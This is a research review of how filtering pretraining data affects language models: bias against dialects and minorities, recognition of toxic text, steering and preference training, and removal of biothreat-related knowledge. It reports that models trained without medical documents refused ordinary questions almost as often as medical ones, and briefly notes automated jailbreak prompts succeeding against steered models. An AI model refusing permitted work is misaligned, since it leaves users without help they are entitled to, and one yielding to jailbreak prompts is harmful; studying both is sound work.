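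Automatic toxicity scores have a different weakness, in that they sometimes flag harmless text. Among the strictest model's continuations that Perspective API scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay", compared with 4.1% for the ordinary model. One of the researchers read 50 of these continuations and judged 34% toxic, 32% harmless and the rest unclear. When a filter has removed most of the real abuse, mistakes make up a larger share of what the classifier still flags.

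### Results from other ways of detoxifying a model

Writers often cite a second paper from 2021 as evidence about filtering, but its authors didn't filter any pretraining data. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, started with GPT-2 medium, an existing OpenAI model, and tried four ways of making it less toxic:

- They trained it further on comments that annotators had labelled nontoxic.
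- With a method called PPLM, they trained a toxicity classifier on the model's internal states and used it to adjust those states as the model wrote.
- With GeDi, they combined the model's word probabilities with those of a smaller model that steers it away from toxic text.
- They generated ten continuations and kept the one that a classifier rated least toxic.

The researchers compared tweets in African American English with white-aligned versions of the same tweets. They also collected harmless tweets that mentioned minorities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Detoxifying the model with PPLM multiplied its perplexity by 2.1 on harmless white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned minorities. Before any detoxification, perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English. GeDi at a high strength raised that ratio to almost 400.

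These effects are much larger than those of filtering. The strictest filter on C4 raised perplexity on the least toxic documents by about 19%, while PPLM more than doubled it on harmless tweets. The texts differ, so the comparison is rough, but the factor of 400 clearly shouldn't be used to predict the effects of filtering a corpus. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) blurs this difference by crediting both 2021 papers with findings about detoxifying training datasets.

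Xu and colleagues tested how well the models wrote, which the filtering experiment did not. They gave the models the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect and asked crowdworkers to compare the continuations with those of the original GPT-2. Detoxified models did worse on topic, fluency and style when the prompt was in African American English. For example, crowdworkers preferred GeDi's continuations for staying on topic only half as often with African American English prompts as with white-aligned ones.

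The suspected cause is bias in the toxicity labels that all four methods rely on, which could affect toxicity filters too. Further training on nontoxic comments is the closest of the four to filtering, because it also works by selecting the training text. But it starts with a model already trained on toxic text, so filtering could have a different effect.

### Women in DALL·E 2's training images

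The best-documented case in which a developer found such an effect and corrected it involves images. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company removed violent and sexual pictures from the hundreds of millions of captioned images used to train DALL·E 2, its image generator. OpenAI trained classifiers on a few hundred positive and negative examples for each category, then had people label the images that were hard for the classifiers. It set the thresholds to catch nearly all the bad images, even though this also removed many good ones. OpenAI reasoned that it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images broke no rule.

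To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on the full dataset and one on the filtered dataset. The filtered model produced less explicit material, but filtering also had a side effect OpenAI hadn't expected. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, while the filtered model drew men almost exclusively.

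OpenAI suspected that the filters had removed a larger share of the pictures of women than of men, because the dataset might show women in sexualised contexts more often and the classifiers might be biased. The filters looked only at the images, so OpenAI could use the captions as a separate check. It counted a handful of words in them before and after filtering, and found that "woman" had become 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. This confirmed that the filters had changed the balance, but it didn't show how much of the change came from the dataset and how much from the classifiers.

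The caption counts also don't fully explain the pictures of chief executives. They imply that the ratio of "woman" to "man" fell by about 9%. If the unfiltered model had drawn 70 men for every 30 women, that drop would give about 72 men for every 28 women. The filters may have removed more women from business pictures than from others, or the model may have exaggerated a small imbalance. OpenAI gave no count of the generated images, so the effect may also have been smaller than "almost exclusively" suggests.

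OpenAI corrected the balance without putting the removed images back. It trained another classifier on equal numbers of images from the two datasets to guess which dataset each image came from, then gave each remaining image $x$ the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}.$$

Because the two datasets supplied equal numbers of images, this ratio estimates how much more common such an image was before filtering. If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of being from the unfiltered dataset, its weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4, and it counts four times in training. OpenAI gives the example of a dataset of half cats and half dogs, from which a filter removes half the cats and three-quarters of the dogs. Twice as many cats as dogs remain, so giving each dog double weight restores the balance.

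The classifier had to be fairly weak, because a very accurate one could learn the filter's exact rule. OpenAI wanted it to recognise only the broad categories that the filter had thinned out. After OpenAI trained the filtered model further with these weights, its pictures for the problem prompts became much more like the unfiltered model's. In the weighted captions, the 14% fall shrank to 1%, and the 6% fall became a 1% rise.

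Weighting can restore a group's share only if enough suitable images survive filtering. If a filter removes every image of a certain kind, weighting can't bring them back, and if it leaves only a few, the model trains on those few repeatedly. The weights are also meant to reproduce the unfiltered dataset, including its surplus of male chief executives.

According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the company relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images for the next version and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation. This enlarged the dataset and reduced the model's bias against generating women. Early testers then got mostly images of people who looked white, young and female, so OpenAI had ChatGPT rewrite vague requests to describe a wider range of people.

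### Later experiments

Many developers also filter image data by caption, keeping only captions written in English. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained three models to match pictures with text using only these captions, and three using captions from every language, machine-translated into English. Training used ten billion examples for each model. On photographs of household objects from around the world, the English-only models were 32.5 percentage points more accurate for the richest homes than for the poorest. The gap was 27.4 points for the models trained on captions from all languages.

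The English-only models did better on ImageNet, the standard test, scoring 70.4% against 68.2%. A developer who checked only ImageNet would have concluded that the filter helped. But these models label pictures, so the experiment measures how well they recognise people's belongings and doesn't test how they treat people.

For text, experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly test whether filtering improves a model's general performance in a language. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that German models trained several times over on a small, strictly filtered corpus beat models trained once on a larger, less filtered corpus. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea, 2025) found that filtering also improved results on several benchmarks in Romanian, which has much less good text than German. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining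 with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) tested quality classifiers in five languages, including Arabic and Danish.

The German and Romanian results suggest that discarding some of a smaller language's text doesn't always make models worse at that language. They don't show whether the filtered models are worse at handling regional dialects or informal writing. *How far can bias go?* (2024) instead traces bias from corpus to model by comparing gender associations in Dolma with those in OLMo, a model trained on it. Because the study uses only one corpus, it can't separate the filter's effect from that of everything else in the data.

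No experiment described here trains language models on filtered and unfiltered data, turns both into assistants, and compares how they serve dialect speakers or religious and sexual minorities.

### When removing abuse helps

Filtering may also improve how a model treats a group. If much of a corpus's text about a group is abusive, the model may learn to associate the group with crime or contempt, and removing the abuse could weaken that association.

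Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) tested this in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, using a small model trained on 100 million words, mostly transcribed speech, children's books, subtitles and other simple text. About 3.4% of the sentences were toxic or hateful. They measured bias by how often the model preferred a stereotyped sentence to a similar one without the stereotype. Removing every toxic sentence reduced this bias significantly and made the model slightly worse at language. Removing the same number of harmless sentences made it equally worse at language but did not reduce bias as much. This comparison matters because better models tend to show more bias on such tests, so a model can appear less biased just because it is worse.

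The researchers also had a larger model rewrite the toxic sentences politely, but this reduced bias only a little. They suggest that the larger model introduced its own biases. A simpler possibility is that the rewriting kept each sentence's meaning, including any stereotypes.

The experiment is the best evidence for this side, but the model is tiny and fills in missing words instead of holding a conversation. The bias test is also crude. One of its two components is CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs on which a model with no preference should score 0.5. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports that OLMo 2 1B scored 0.21 for religion before training began, when it had learned nothing about any religion. Something other than learned prejudice, perhaps sentence length, must affect the score. Comparing two models on the same pairs reduces this problem but may not remove it.

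The C4 experiment also gives some support. When Welbl and colleagues prompted models with tweets in African American English, people gave the ordinary model's continuations an average toxicity score of 0.11, and the most strictly filtered model's 0.02. For white-aligned prompts, the score fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Each average comes from 100 continuations, and neither fall is twice its standard error, so the sizes of the falls are uncertain. But there is no sign that filtering made the model's continuations of tweets in the dialect more toxic, even though it made the model worse at predicting text in the dialect.

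### What post-training repairs or hides

Post-training could teach a model some of what the filter removed. Pouget and colleagues tested a version of this with images by switching English-only models to worldwide data late in training. On landmarks from many countries, the English-only models scored 43.8% and the worldwide models 49.5%. Using worldwide data for the last sixth of training raised the English-only models' score to 46.2%, closing less than half of the gap, and using it for the last third raised it to 49.2%. These switches took a great deal of data, and developers of language models typically devote a much smaller share of training to post-training.

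Post-training can also hide a bias without removing it. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) compared the stereotypes of GPT-3, which wasn't trained on human feedback, with those of GPT-3.5, which was. Human feedback made the model's stated opinions of African Americans more favourable but didn't improve its judgements of people whose race it could infer only from their dialect. The paper suggests that filtering and human feedback remove open racism, while nothing in the usual training process addresses prejudice against a dialect. A developer who tests a model only by asking about a group by name could therefore miss a serious bias. But the two models differ in other ways, and neither has a version trained without its filters, so the comparison can't show whether filtering strengthens this prejudice.

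Some parts of post-training may add to the harm. Developers often use a reward model, a program that scores an assistant's answers so that training can favour the better ones. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) examines bias against African American English in reward models, and *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that their accuracy falls by an average of 4% on such text. Guardrails, which check requests and answers during use, can also discriminate. Among sentences that at least one pretraining filter had flagged, Stranisci and colleagues found that Meta's Llama Guard flagged 38.1% of those mentioning transgender people and 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Restoring filtered text to the corpus wouldn't correct either problem.

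### From a smaller share of the corpus to worse treatment

The argument that filtering harms members of a rare group has five steps, and the evidence gets weaker along the way.

| Step | Evidence | Measured or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The filter removes more of the group's text | Audits of C4 and other corpora | Measured, though the dialect labels are unreliable |
| The model predicts the group's text less well | Welbl and colleagues | Measured in one small model with strict filters |
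| Its replies to the group get worse | Xu and colleagues, for other methods | Inferred for filtering |
| The difference survives post-training | Pouget and colleagues, for images | Inferred for text |
| Users are worse off | Arguments about likely harms | Inferred |

The second step could be weaker in today's much larger models, because they may need less text to learn a dialect, or stronger, because they may lose more ability when that text is filtered out.

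Xu and colleagues predict that speakers of African American English would have to switch to white-aligned English to get good service, which is tiring and may discourage them from using the system. They also fear that models will avoid whole subjects, as Microsoft's chatbot Zo did when it would discuss Christianity but not Islam. Zo's avoidance of Islam resulted from efforts to detoxify it, and nobody has shown that filtering the corpus alone would have the same effect. *Dialect vs Demographics* attributes worse treatment of dialect speakers to the scarcity of their writing in pretraining data, but it offers this as an explanation for bias in finished models and does not test it by experimenting on the data.

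## Does a model that has seen less toxic text still recognise it?

Filtering toxic text out of pretraining data can reduce toxicity generation (a model's tendency to produce toxic text), but it may also reduce toxicity identification (its ability to recognise such text). That could do harm, because companies use language models to moderate comments, and an assistant has to notice that a request is hateful or dangerous before it can refuse.

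Jeff Wu made an early version of this argument in *Filtering vs finetuning* (2021). Even if a developer removes every racist document, a user can still ask for an essay defending a racist thesis, and a capable model may write one by generalising from other essays. Wu preferred to keep the racist text in pretraining, where the model gains knowledge, and then train the model to argue against such a thesis. Wu compared this to teaching a child about racism and how to combat it rather than sheltering them from it, but called the analogy very imperfect.

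Wu also expected filtering to work less well as models improved, because a better model can infer the intent behind a racist essay without having seen similar ones. But that prediction also weakens the case for keeping toxic text, since a model that can work out what a racist essay would contain can probably recognise one too.

### Toxicity filters at five thresholds

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran the first controlled test in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of C4 and the Pile, an open corpus of web pages, books, code, scientific papers and other sources. For the toxicity experiments, they scored every document with Perspective API and discarded those above a threshold of 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3. They also tried C4's blocklist, which their basic version of C4 omitted, and an inverse filter that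 removed the least toxic documents, those scoring below 0.06.

To measure how well each model identifies toxic language, they trained it further on labelled examples and tested it on new ones. Social Bias Frames contains offensive stereotypes, Toxigen contains subtle hostility toward minorities, and DynaHate contains hate speech written to be hard for classifiers to detect. They used two rounds of DynaHate, for four tests in total. Each score is the chance that the model rates a toxic text as more toxic than a harmless one.

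They measured how often the models generated toxic text without any further training, mainly by counting how often at least one of a model's 25 continuations of a prompt scored 0.5 or more on Perspective API. They also tested the models on about 30 sets of ordinary questions. The table gives the average percentage change relative to a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

| Filter | C4 kept | Identification | Toxic output | Question answering | Pile kept | Identification | Toxic output |
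|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse | 92.2% | +1.4 | +15.6 | +1.7 | not tested | | |
| 0.95 | 97.7% | −0.7 | 0.0 | +0.2 | 99.1% | −0.5 | −1.9 |
| 0.9 | 94.9% | −0.9 | −9.0 | −0.7 | 97.4% | −0.9 | −9.2 |
| 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6 | −23.8 | −1.2 | 90.8% | −1.0 | −18.1 |
| 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8 | −35.0 | −2.0 | 80.7% | −1.6 | −26.7 |
| 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2 | −52.1 | −2.7 | 60.1% | −2.7 | −31.1 |
| Blocklist | 78.6% | −1.8 | −25.6 | not given | 70.7% | −1.6 | −28.0 |

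The conference version of Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2024) lists the −2.7 for question answering in the row for the 0.5 threshold. This is probably a copying mistake, since that figure and another in the same row match the fuller results for the 0.3 threshold.

Each stricter threshold made the models worse at identifying toxic text, on both corpora. On C4, the 0.5 threshold cut toxic output by about a third and identification scores by less than 2%. The scores start close to their maximum, so percentage changes make the loss look small. On average, the unfiltered model ranked a harmless text above a toxic one 11.1% of the time, which rose to 12.7% with the 0.5 threshold and 15.7% with the 0.3 threshold.

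Most of the decline in performance at the strictest threshold was on DynaHate. In its harder round, the rate of wrong rankings rose from 15.8% to 24.4%, while on the other two datasets it rose by less than two percentage points. The filtered model could still recognise most hostility, but it did much worse on examples written to get past a classifier, as a determined abuser's messages would be.

Ordinary filters are milder, and the 0.9 threshold comes closest to the cut that the developers of Apertus made. On C4, it reduced the model's performance at identifying toxic text by 0.9% and its toxic output by 9%. The blocklist harmed identification on C4 as much as the 0.5 threshold did, but reduced toxic output less. Part of that difference may come from the measurement, since the threshold filters removed documents based on scores from Perspective API, which also scored the output.

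Longpre and colleagues had the budget for only one training run per filter. They report two sets of scores for unfiltered C4, with almost the same average but differences of up to 1.9 points on a single test. A change of 0.9% from one filter could therefore be chance. The steady decline over five thresholds on both corpora is harder to explain by chance.

### Less toxic text or less text

A stricter filter also leaves less text of every kind. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the models trained on strictly filtered data saw fewer distinct documents. Longpre and colleagues suggest that this may explain the losses in question answering. They didn't settle the question by training a model on a random 61% of C4, but some of their other experiments help answer it.

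The study also removed each of the Pile's sources in turn, and the kind of text removed mattered more than the amount. Removing code and mathematics left 80.9% of the corpus, almost the same share as the toxicity filter left at the 0.5 threshold. Toxicity identification rose by 0.2% without code and mathematics, but fell by 1.6% with the toxicity filter. Removing books, which made up only 6.9% of the corpus but are among the sources with the most toxic text, lowered identification by 1.3%.

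The inverse filter supports this conclusion. It removed 7.8% of C4, more than the toxicity filter did at the 0.9 threshold, but identification improved. Removing the mildest documents raises the share of toxic ones, so the model trains on more toxic text in the same number of steps. Longpre and colleagues recommend inverse filters to developers who mainly want a model to recognise toxicity, though the filter also increased toxic output by 15.6%.

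Quality filters also separate the effect of the amount of text from the effect of its toxicity. Longpre and colleagues write in one caption that quality filtering improved toxicity identification and in another that filtering reduced it. Their numbers support the first caption.

| C4 kept by the quality filter | Identification | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|
| 90.6% | −0.1 | +7.3 |
| 83.9% | +1.1 | +10.4 |
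| 73.3% | +1.2 | +11.1 |
| 45.6% | +1.8 | +9.6 |

Removing more than half of a model's training text can thus make it better at recognising abuse. The quality classifier favoured text that resembles books and Wikipedia, and highly toxic documents had higher quality scores than mildly toxic ones, partly because books contain a lot of strong language and sex. Models trained with the strictest quality filter averaged 90.3 on identification, slightly above the 90.1 for the inverse filter. Adding a quality filter might therefore offset a toxicity filter's harm to identification, but Longpre and colleagues did not test the two together.

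### Adding 4chan to the corpus

Longpre and colleagues concluded that pretraining should aim to make models good at identifying toxic text, and that developers should curb toxic output afterwards. This advice works only if later methods can control a model that has learned to be more abusive. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by training one-billion-parameter OLMo models on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with few rules and a lot of abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points, with two training runs for each mixture. They kept the amount of clean text from C4 constant, so the models with more 4chan text also trained on more text in total.

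Li and colleagues expected the added abuse to help because of how networks store concepts. A network represents many concepts as directions in the space of its activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text. It has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. They defined the entanglement of concept $i$ as

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

where $v_i$ is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1. Entanglement is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. At an entanglement of 0.8, pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity would also move them 0.8 units along some other concept, which may be harmless. In a toy network with twelve concepts and four dimensions, a concept that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, and adding examples of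 it reduced the difference.

Li and colleagues looked for a similar effect in the OLMo models using probes, which are simple classifiers that receive a model's activations instead of the text. If a probe can separate toxic from harmless text, the activations must contain that distinction in an easily readable form. The researchers trained a probe on each of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. Probes on the model trained on data with 25% 4chan text were more accurate on average than those on the model trained only on C4, by roughly 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points. The difference is small, but the model trained with 4chan text also had more heads with very accurate probes, and these heads matter most for the next step.

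In that step, called steering, the researchers shifted the activations of 30 selected heads away from toxicity while the model wrote. The table shows the average toxicity of the continuations for two sets of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the model's loss on ordinary web text.

| Training text | Steering | Toxigen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
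| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

The model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the C4 model without steering, but less toxic at every steering strength. Strong steering also damages a model's general ability, so the comparison is fairest between models with a similar loss. The 4chan model with weak steering was less toxic and had a lower loss than the C4 model with medium steering. At losses near 2.87, the 4chan model was much less toxic on the Toxigen prompts but slightly more toxic on the others.

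The figures only partly fit the entanglement theory. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the C4 model. If toxicity were less entangled in the 4chan model, steering should have done less damage to everything else. The same setting may have moved the 4chan model's activations further, which would explain both its larger drop in toxicity and its larger rise in loss.

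The benefit was greatest at 10% 4chan text. Above that, the steered models became more toxic again but stayed less toxic than the steered C4 model. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replaced steering with direct preference optimisation, a common post-training method that teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. On the Toxigen prompts, toxicity fell from 38.9 with no 4chan text to 33.9 with 5%, 27.5 with 10% and 26.9 with 15%, then rose to 29.3 with 20%. With training on example answers alone, the improvement was less than two points at any proportion.

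Attacks using automatically generated prompts meant to force harmful answers succeeded on 46% of 200 requests against the strongly steered C4 model and on 38.5% against the strongly steered 4chan model. With so few requests, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

These results show that a model can be more toxic after pretraining and still easier to detoxify, but not that ordinary toxicity filters are a mistake. GPT-4o labelled about 4% of the pages in raw Common Crawl toxic, so the mixture with 5% 4chan text is the closest to unfiltered web data. That mixture gave about half the best mixture's improvement under preference optimisation. 4chan posts also differ from the abuse on ordinary web pages.

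### Harmless posts from the same forum

Li and colleagues didn't train a comparison model with harmless forum posts added, so we can't tell from their results how much of the benefit came from the abuse and how much from conversational text. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) included such a comparison in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. They took a nearly finished OLMo model, whose training data had passed through Dolma's toxicity filter, and continued its pretraining for four billion tokens. In one version, about 5% of this text came from Reddit documents that the filter would have rejected. In another, they added only the nontoxic sentences from those documents.

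They then used probes to test how well each model separated toxic from harmless comments. The full documents improved recognition, but the nontoxic sentences alone didn't. In shorter runs with between 20 million and 320 million tokens of toxic text, more toxic text consistently improved recognition. This is good evidence that the abuse itself matters, although the version with only nontoxic sentences also had less than half as much Reddit text.

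A model can learn to recognise toxic text without learning to write as much of it. Wang and colleagues also included the toxic passages in some models' input without training them to predict those passages. These models recognised toxicity better than the model trained on the same text in the ordinary way, and wrote much less toxic text. Later instruction training improved recognition in every version, including the one that had seen no added toxic text, so post-training can supply some of the recognition that pretraining didn't.

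All of these experiments used models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. A larger model trained on trillions of tokens will still be trained on a great deal of abuse after filtering, because toxicity filters such as Perspective API miss much of it. Such a model may also need fewer examples, as Wu expected. None of these experiments show how much a toxicity filter reduces the ability of a model that size to identify toxic text.

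### Refusing questions about an unknown subject

A model that has never read about a dangerous pathogen may not be able to tell that a question about it is dangerous. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied this problem using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and filtered the medical text in one of three ways: removing whole documents, replacing only the medical tokens with a placeholder, or letting the model read those tokens without training it to predict them.

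The first test used probes to check whether the models' activations distinguished medical tokens from other tokens. Probes on models trained on filtered data were only slightly less accurate than those on an unfiltered model, and the difference shrank as the models got larger.

They then taught the largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The medical questions came from HealthSearchQA, a collection of common health searches, and the others from Alpaca, a set of general instructions. A separate language model judged whether each response to new questions was a refusal. The results depended heavily on the type of filter:

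- The model trained without the medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and refused ordinary questions no more often.
- The model that could read the medical tokens refused slightly fewer medical questions than the unfiltered one.
- The model trained without the medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

The last result matters most for current practice, since developers usually remove whole documents. But the failure may depend on how the model is taught to refuse. When Rathi and Radford taught the models to answer with a single refusal marker instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model refused few ordinary questions and was only slightly worse than the unfiltered model on medical questions.

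Another model refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, so the unfiltered model can't have refused much more than half of them. The refusal training was therefore fairly weak, and the differences between the models might shrink with the more extensive training that commercial assistants receive.

Rathi and Radford argue that their findings don't contradict those on toxicity. Medicine has its own vocabulary, so a model trained without it can learn to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. Toxic text consists mostly of ordinary words that the model has seen in harmless contexts, so the model can't recognise abuse by its unfamiliar words. A further test supports this explanation. Probes on small models trained without medical tokens separated medical from nonmedical text about as well as probes on an unfiltered model, but were much worse at separating neurology from infectious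 disease.

This is enough for a model to refuse a whole subject, but not to answer a question about vaccination while refusing one about making a virus more infectious. If the explanation is right, a model might also refuse questions about harmless subjects it has rarely seen. Alpaca's questions are mostly about familiar things, so they don't test this. A better test would also filter out a harmless subject, such as a craft or a sport, and check whether the model refuses questions about it.

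A model that fails to recognise a dangerous question may do little harm if it lacks the knowledge to answer. Rathi and Radford's filtered models often replied to medical questions with repetition or false statements. Recognition matters more when the user supplies the missing knowledge, for example by pasting in a technical paper and asking for help. The model may then be able to help even though it never learned that the subject is dangerous.

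*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering text related to biological threats, draws a similar distinction between knowledge and behaviour. It reports that filtering seems to protect durably against unwanted scientific knowledge, but not against toxicity or attempts to comply with harmful requests. One explanation it considers, from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), is that a model sometimes has to understand harmful behaviour to resist it. The toxicity studies fit this explanation better than the medical ones, because a model can learn to refuse medical questions without understanding them.

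### Recognition by a separate classifier

A developer can keep the removed text and train a separate moderation classifier on it as a guardrail, so the assistant doesn't have to recognise all toxic text itself. Anyone who filters with a classifier already has a program that recognises the unwanted text, at least roughly. Maini and colleagues trained theirs on only 10,000 labelled examples before using it to filter 600 billion tokens.

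*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu et al.) describes HarmFormer, a classifier trained on 253,000 labelled web pages, including the harmful ones that a filter would remove. It detected toxic pages with a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.81. Hate-BERT, an older model specialised in abusive language, had a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 0.29 on the paper's test pages. HarmFormer did much worse on ideological harm, with a recall of 0.57. GPT-4o labelled the training and test pages, so these figures measure agreement with GPT-4o, which itself makes mistakes.

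The experiment by Longpre and colleagues also applies more to moderation classifiers than to assistants, because they trained every model on labelled toxic text before testing it, as a company would when turning a language model into a moderation tool. The models with filtered pretraining data still did worse, so labelled examples don't fully make up for the missing text. A developer who wants a good classifier should therefore start from a model whose pretraining data included toxic text, even if the assistant's pretraining data did not.

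A separate classifier has other weaknesses. If it also filtered the corpus, it will miss the same kinds of abuse in conversation that it missed in the corpus. Users who download an open-weight model can run it without the classifier. And although a classifier can block a message, the assistant itself has to understand abuse to explain to a teenager why a joke was cruel, or to respond sensibly to someone who describes being harassed.

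## Does filtering keep dangerous knowledge out of a model?

Between August 2025 and October 2026, three research teams tested topic filters by training models with and without material on a dangerous subject. Two teams filtered prose and one filtered protein sequences. In all three studies, filtering lowered a model's scores on the removed subject and did little measurable harm to its other abilities. Two of the teams also tested whether the effect lasts, and reached different conclusions.

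### A blocklist and a classifier for biology text

The most thorough test with prose is *Deep Ignorance*, by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from the web corpus DCLM. The last 50 billion, used in a final stage called annealing, were half web pages and half scientific papers, encyclopedia articles, and questions and answers. They tried to filter out what they call biothreat proxy knowledge, which is closely related to the science of biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself.

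The filter has two stages, a blocklist and a classifier. To build the blocklist, the researchers had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on the target subjects and judge whether each term was relevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in those papers rather than in papers on general biology, which left 6,178 terms. Documents containing two or more of these terms went to the classifier, which was trained on 198,184 labelled documents. More than 90% of documents never reached the classifier, so building and running both stages took only 0.83% as much computing power as training the model.

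The "strong" filter is simpler than the "weak" one. It skips the classifier and discards every document with two or more listed terms, which removed 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of annealing documents. The "weak" filter treats the pretraining text the same way but applies both the term list and the classifier to the annealing text, where it removed 4.96%. To keep the amount of training equal, the filtered models were trained on a small part of the remaining text more than once.

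The blocklist caught 98% of the target documents in a test set. But according to the published counts, a language model found the target knowledge in only 11% of about 75,000 DCLM web pages that the blocklist had flagged. If those pages were typical, the strong filter discarded about eight other web pages for each one it was meant to remove. The blocklist includes terms that are common in ordinary medical writing, such as "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "microcephaly".

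### Testing what a model doesn't know

The researchers measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 expert-written questions, each with four possible answers. Random guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. Three other language models scored between 50% and 55% when they saw only the answers. A filtered model could therefore seem to have knowledge that it lacks.

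To reduce this problem, O'Brien and colleagues dropped the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the answer choices alone. The unfiltered model scored 73% on these and 43% on the remaining 868. Some of the dropped questions may have been valid tests of knowledge, since a model that knows biology can sometimes pick the right answer because it is the only true statement of the four.

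They also ran a version in which the model never sees the four answers together. For a question $q$, the researchers calculate how probable the model finds each answer $a$, and count as its choice

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \; \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i=1}^{|a|} \ln p(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}),$$

where $|a|$ is the length of the answer, so that long answers aren't at a disadvantage. This makes it harder to eliminate wrong answers by comparing them. It doesn't work for questions with answers such as "all of the above", so the researchers excluded 197 questions and kept 1,076.

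The table gives the share of correct answers, in percent, on both versions and on four tests of general ability.

| Test | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, answers shown | 43.0 | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| WMDP-Bio, answers not shown | 36.3 | 26.8 | 24.4 |
| MMLU (school and university subjects) | 44.9 | 44.8 | 43.2 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4 | 76.9 | 75.7 |
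| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1 | 54.1 | 47.3 |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 55.8 | 55.8 | 55.9 |

How much the filtered models appear to know depends on the version of the test. When the test didn't show the answer choices, the model trained on strongly filtered data did no better than guessing. When it did show them, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance and the filtered models scored 9 or 10 points above it, so roughly half of the measured knowledge remained. Some of that may be general biology knowledge, which is enough to rule out a poor answer.

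Less practice with multiple-choice questions doesn't explain the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models. The researchers trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 99,000 such questions about other subjects, and both gained about two points on WMDP-Bio.

The filtered models show no consistent loss of general ability. The seven-point rise on LAMBADA under the weak filter is probably not a benefit of filtering, because extra practice with multiple-choice questions changed scores on the same test by eight to ten points. The paper reports one model for each filter, so a difference of a point or two could be chance.

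The researchers also tested ordinary biology knowledge with MMLU's high school and college biology questions, and report that filtering had only minor effects. They left virology and medical genetics out of that test because those subjects overlap with WMDP-Bio, so the experiment didn't measure any damage to knowledge of harmless virology, the subject closest to what the filter targeted.

### Harmless documents that the filter removed

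An appendix to *Deep Ignorance* prints twelve randomly chosen documents that the weak filter removed from the annealing text, two from each of six sources. Both the blocklist and the classifier had flagged them. Several are medical: a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease, a study of hepatitis B patients, a report on lung transplant rejection, and an answer about making amoxicillin work against resistant bacteria. Others have almost nothing to do with biology:

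- a news report on oil prices during the Omicron wave of COVID-19
- a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short
- a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering
- a set of French translation exercises, one of which mentions drought monitoring

None of the twelve documents is close to instructions for a weapon. Twelve is too few to give an error rate, and the sample takes two from each source even though most of the removed documents were scientific papers or web pages. Still, the researchers conclude that their filters probably have high false positive rates. The filters often removed non-technical pages about the pandemic by mistake, and most of the posts they removed from StackExchange, a collection of question-and-answer sites, were probably mistakes too.

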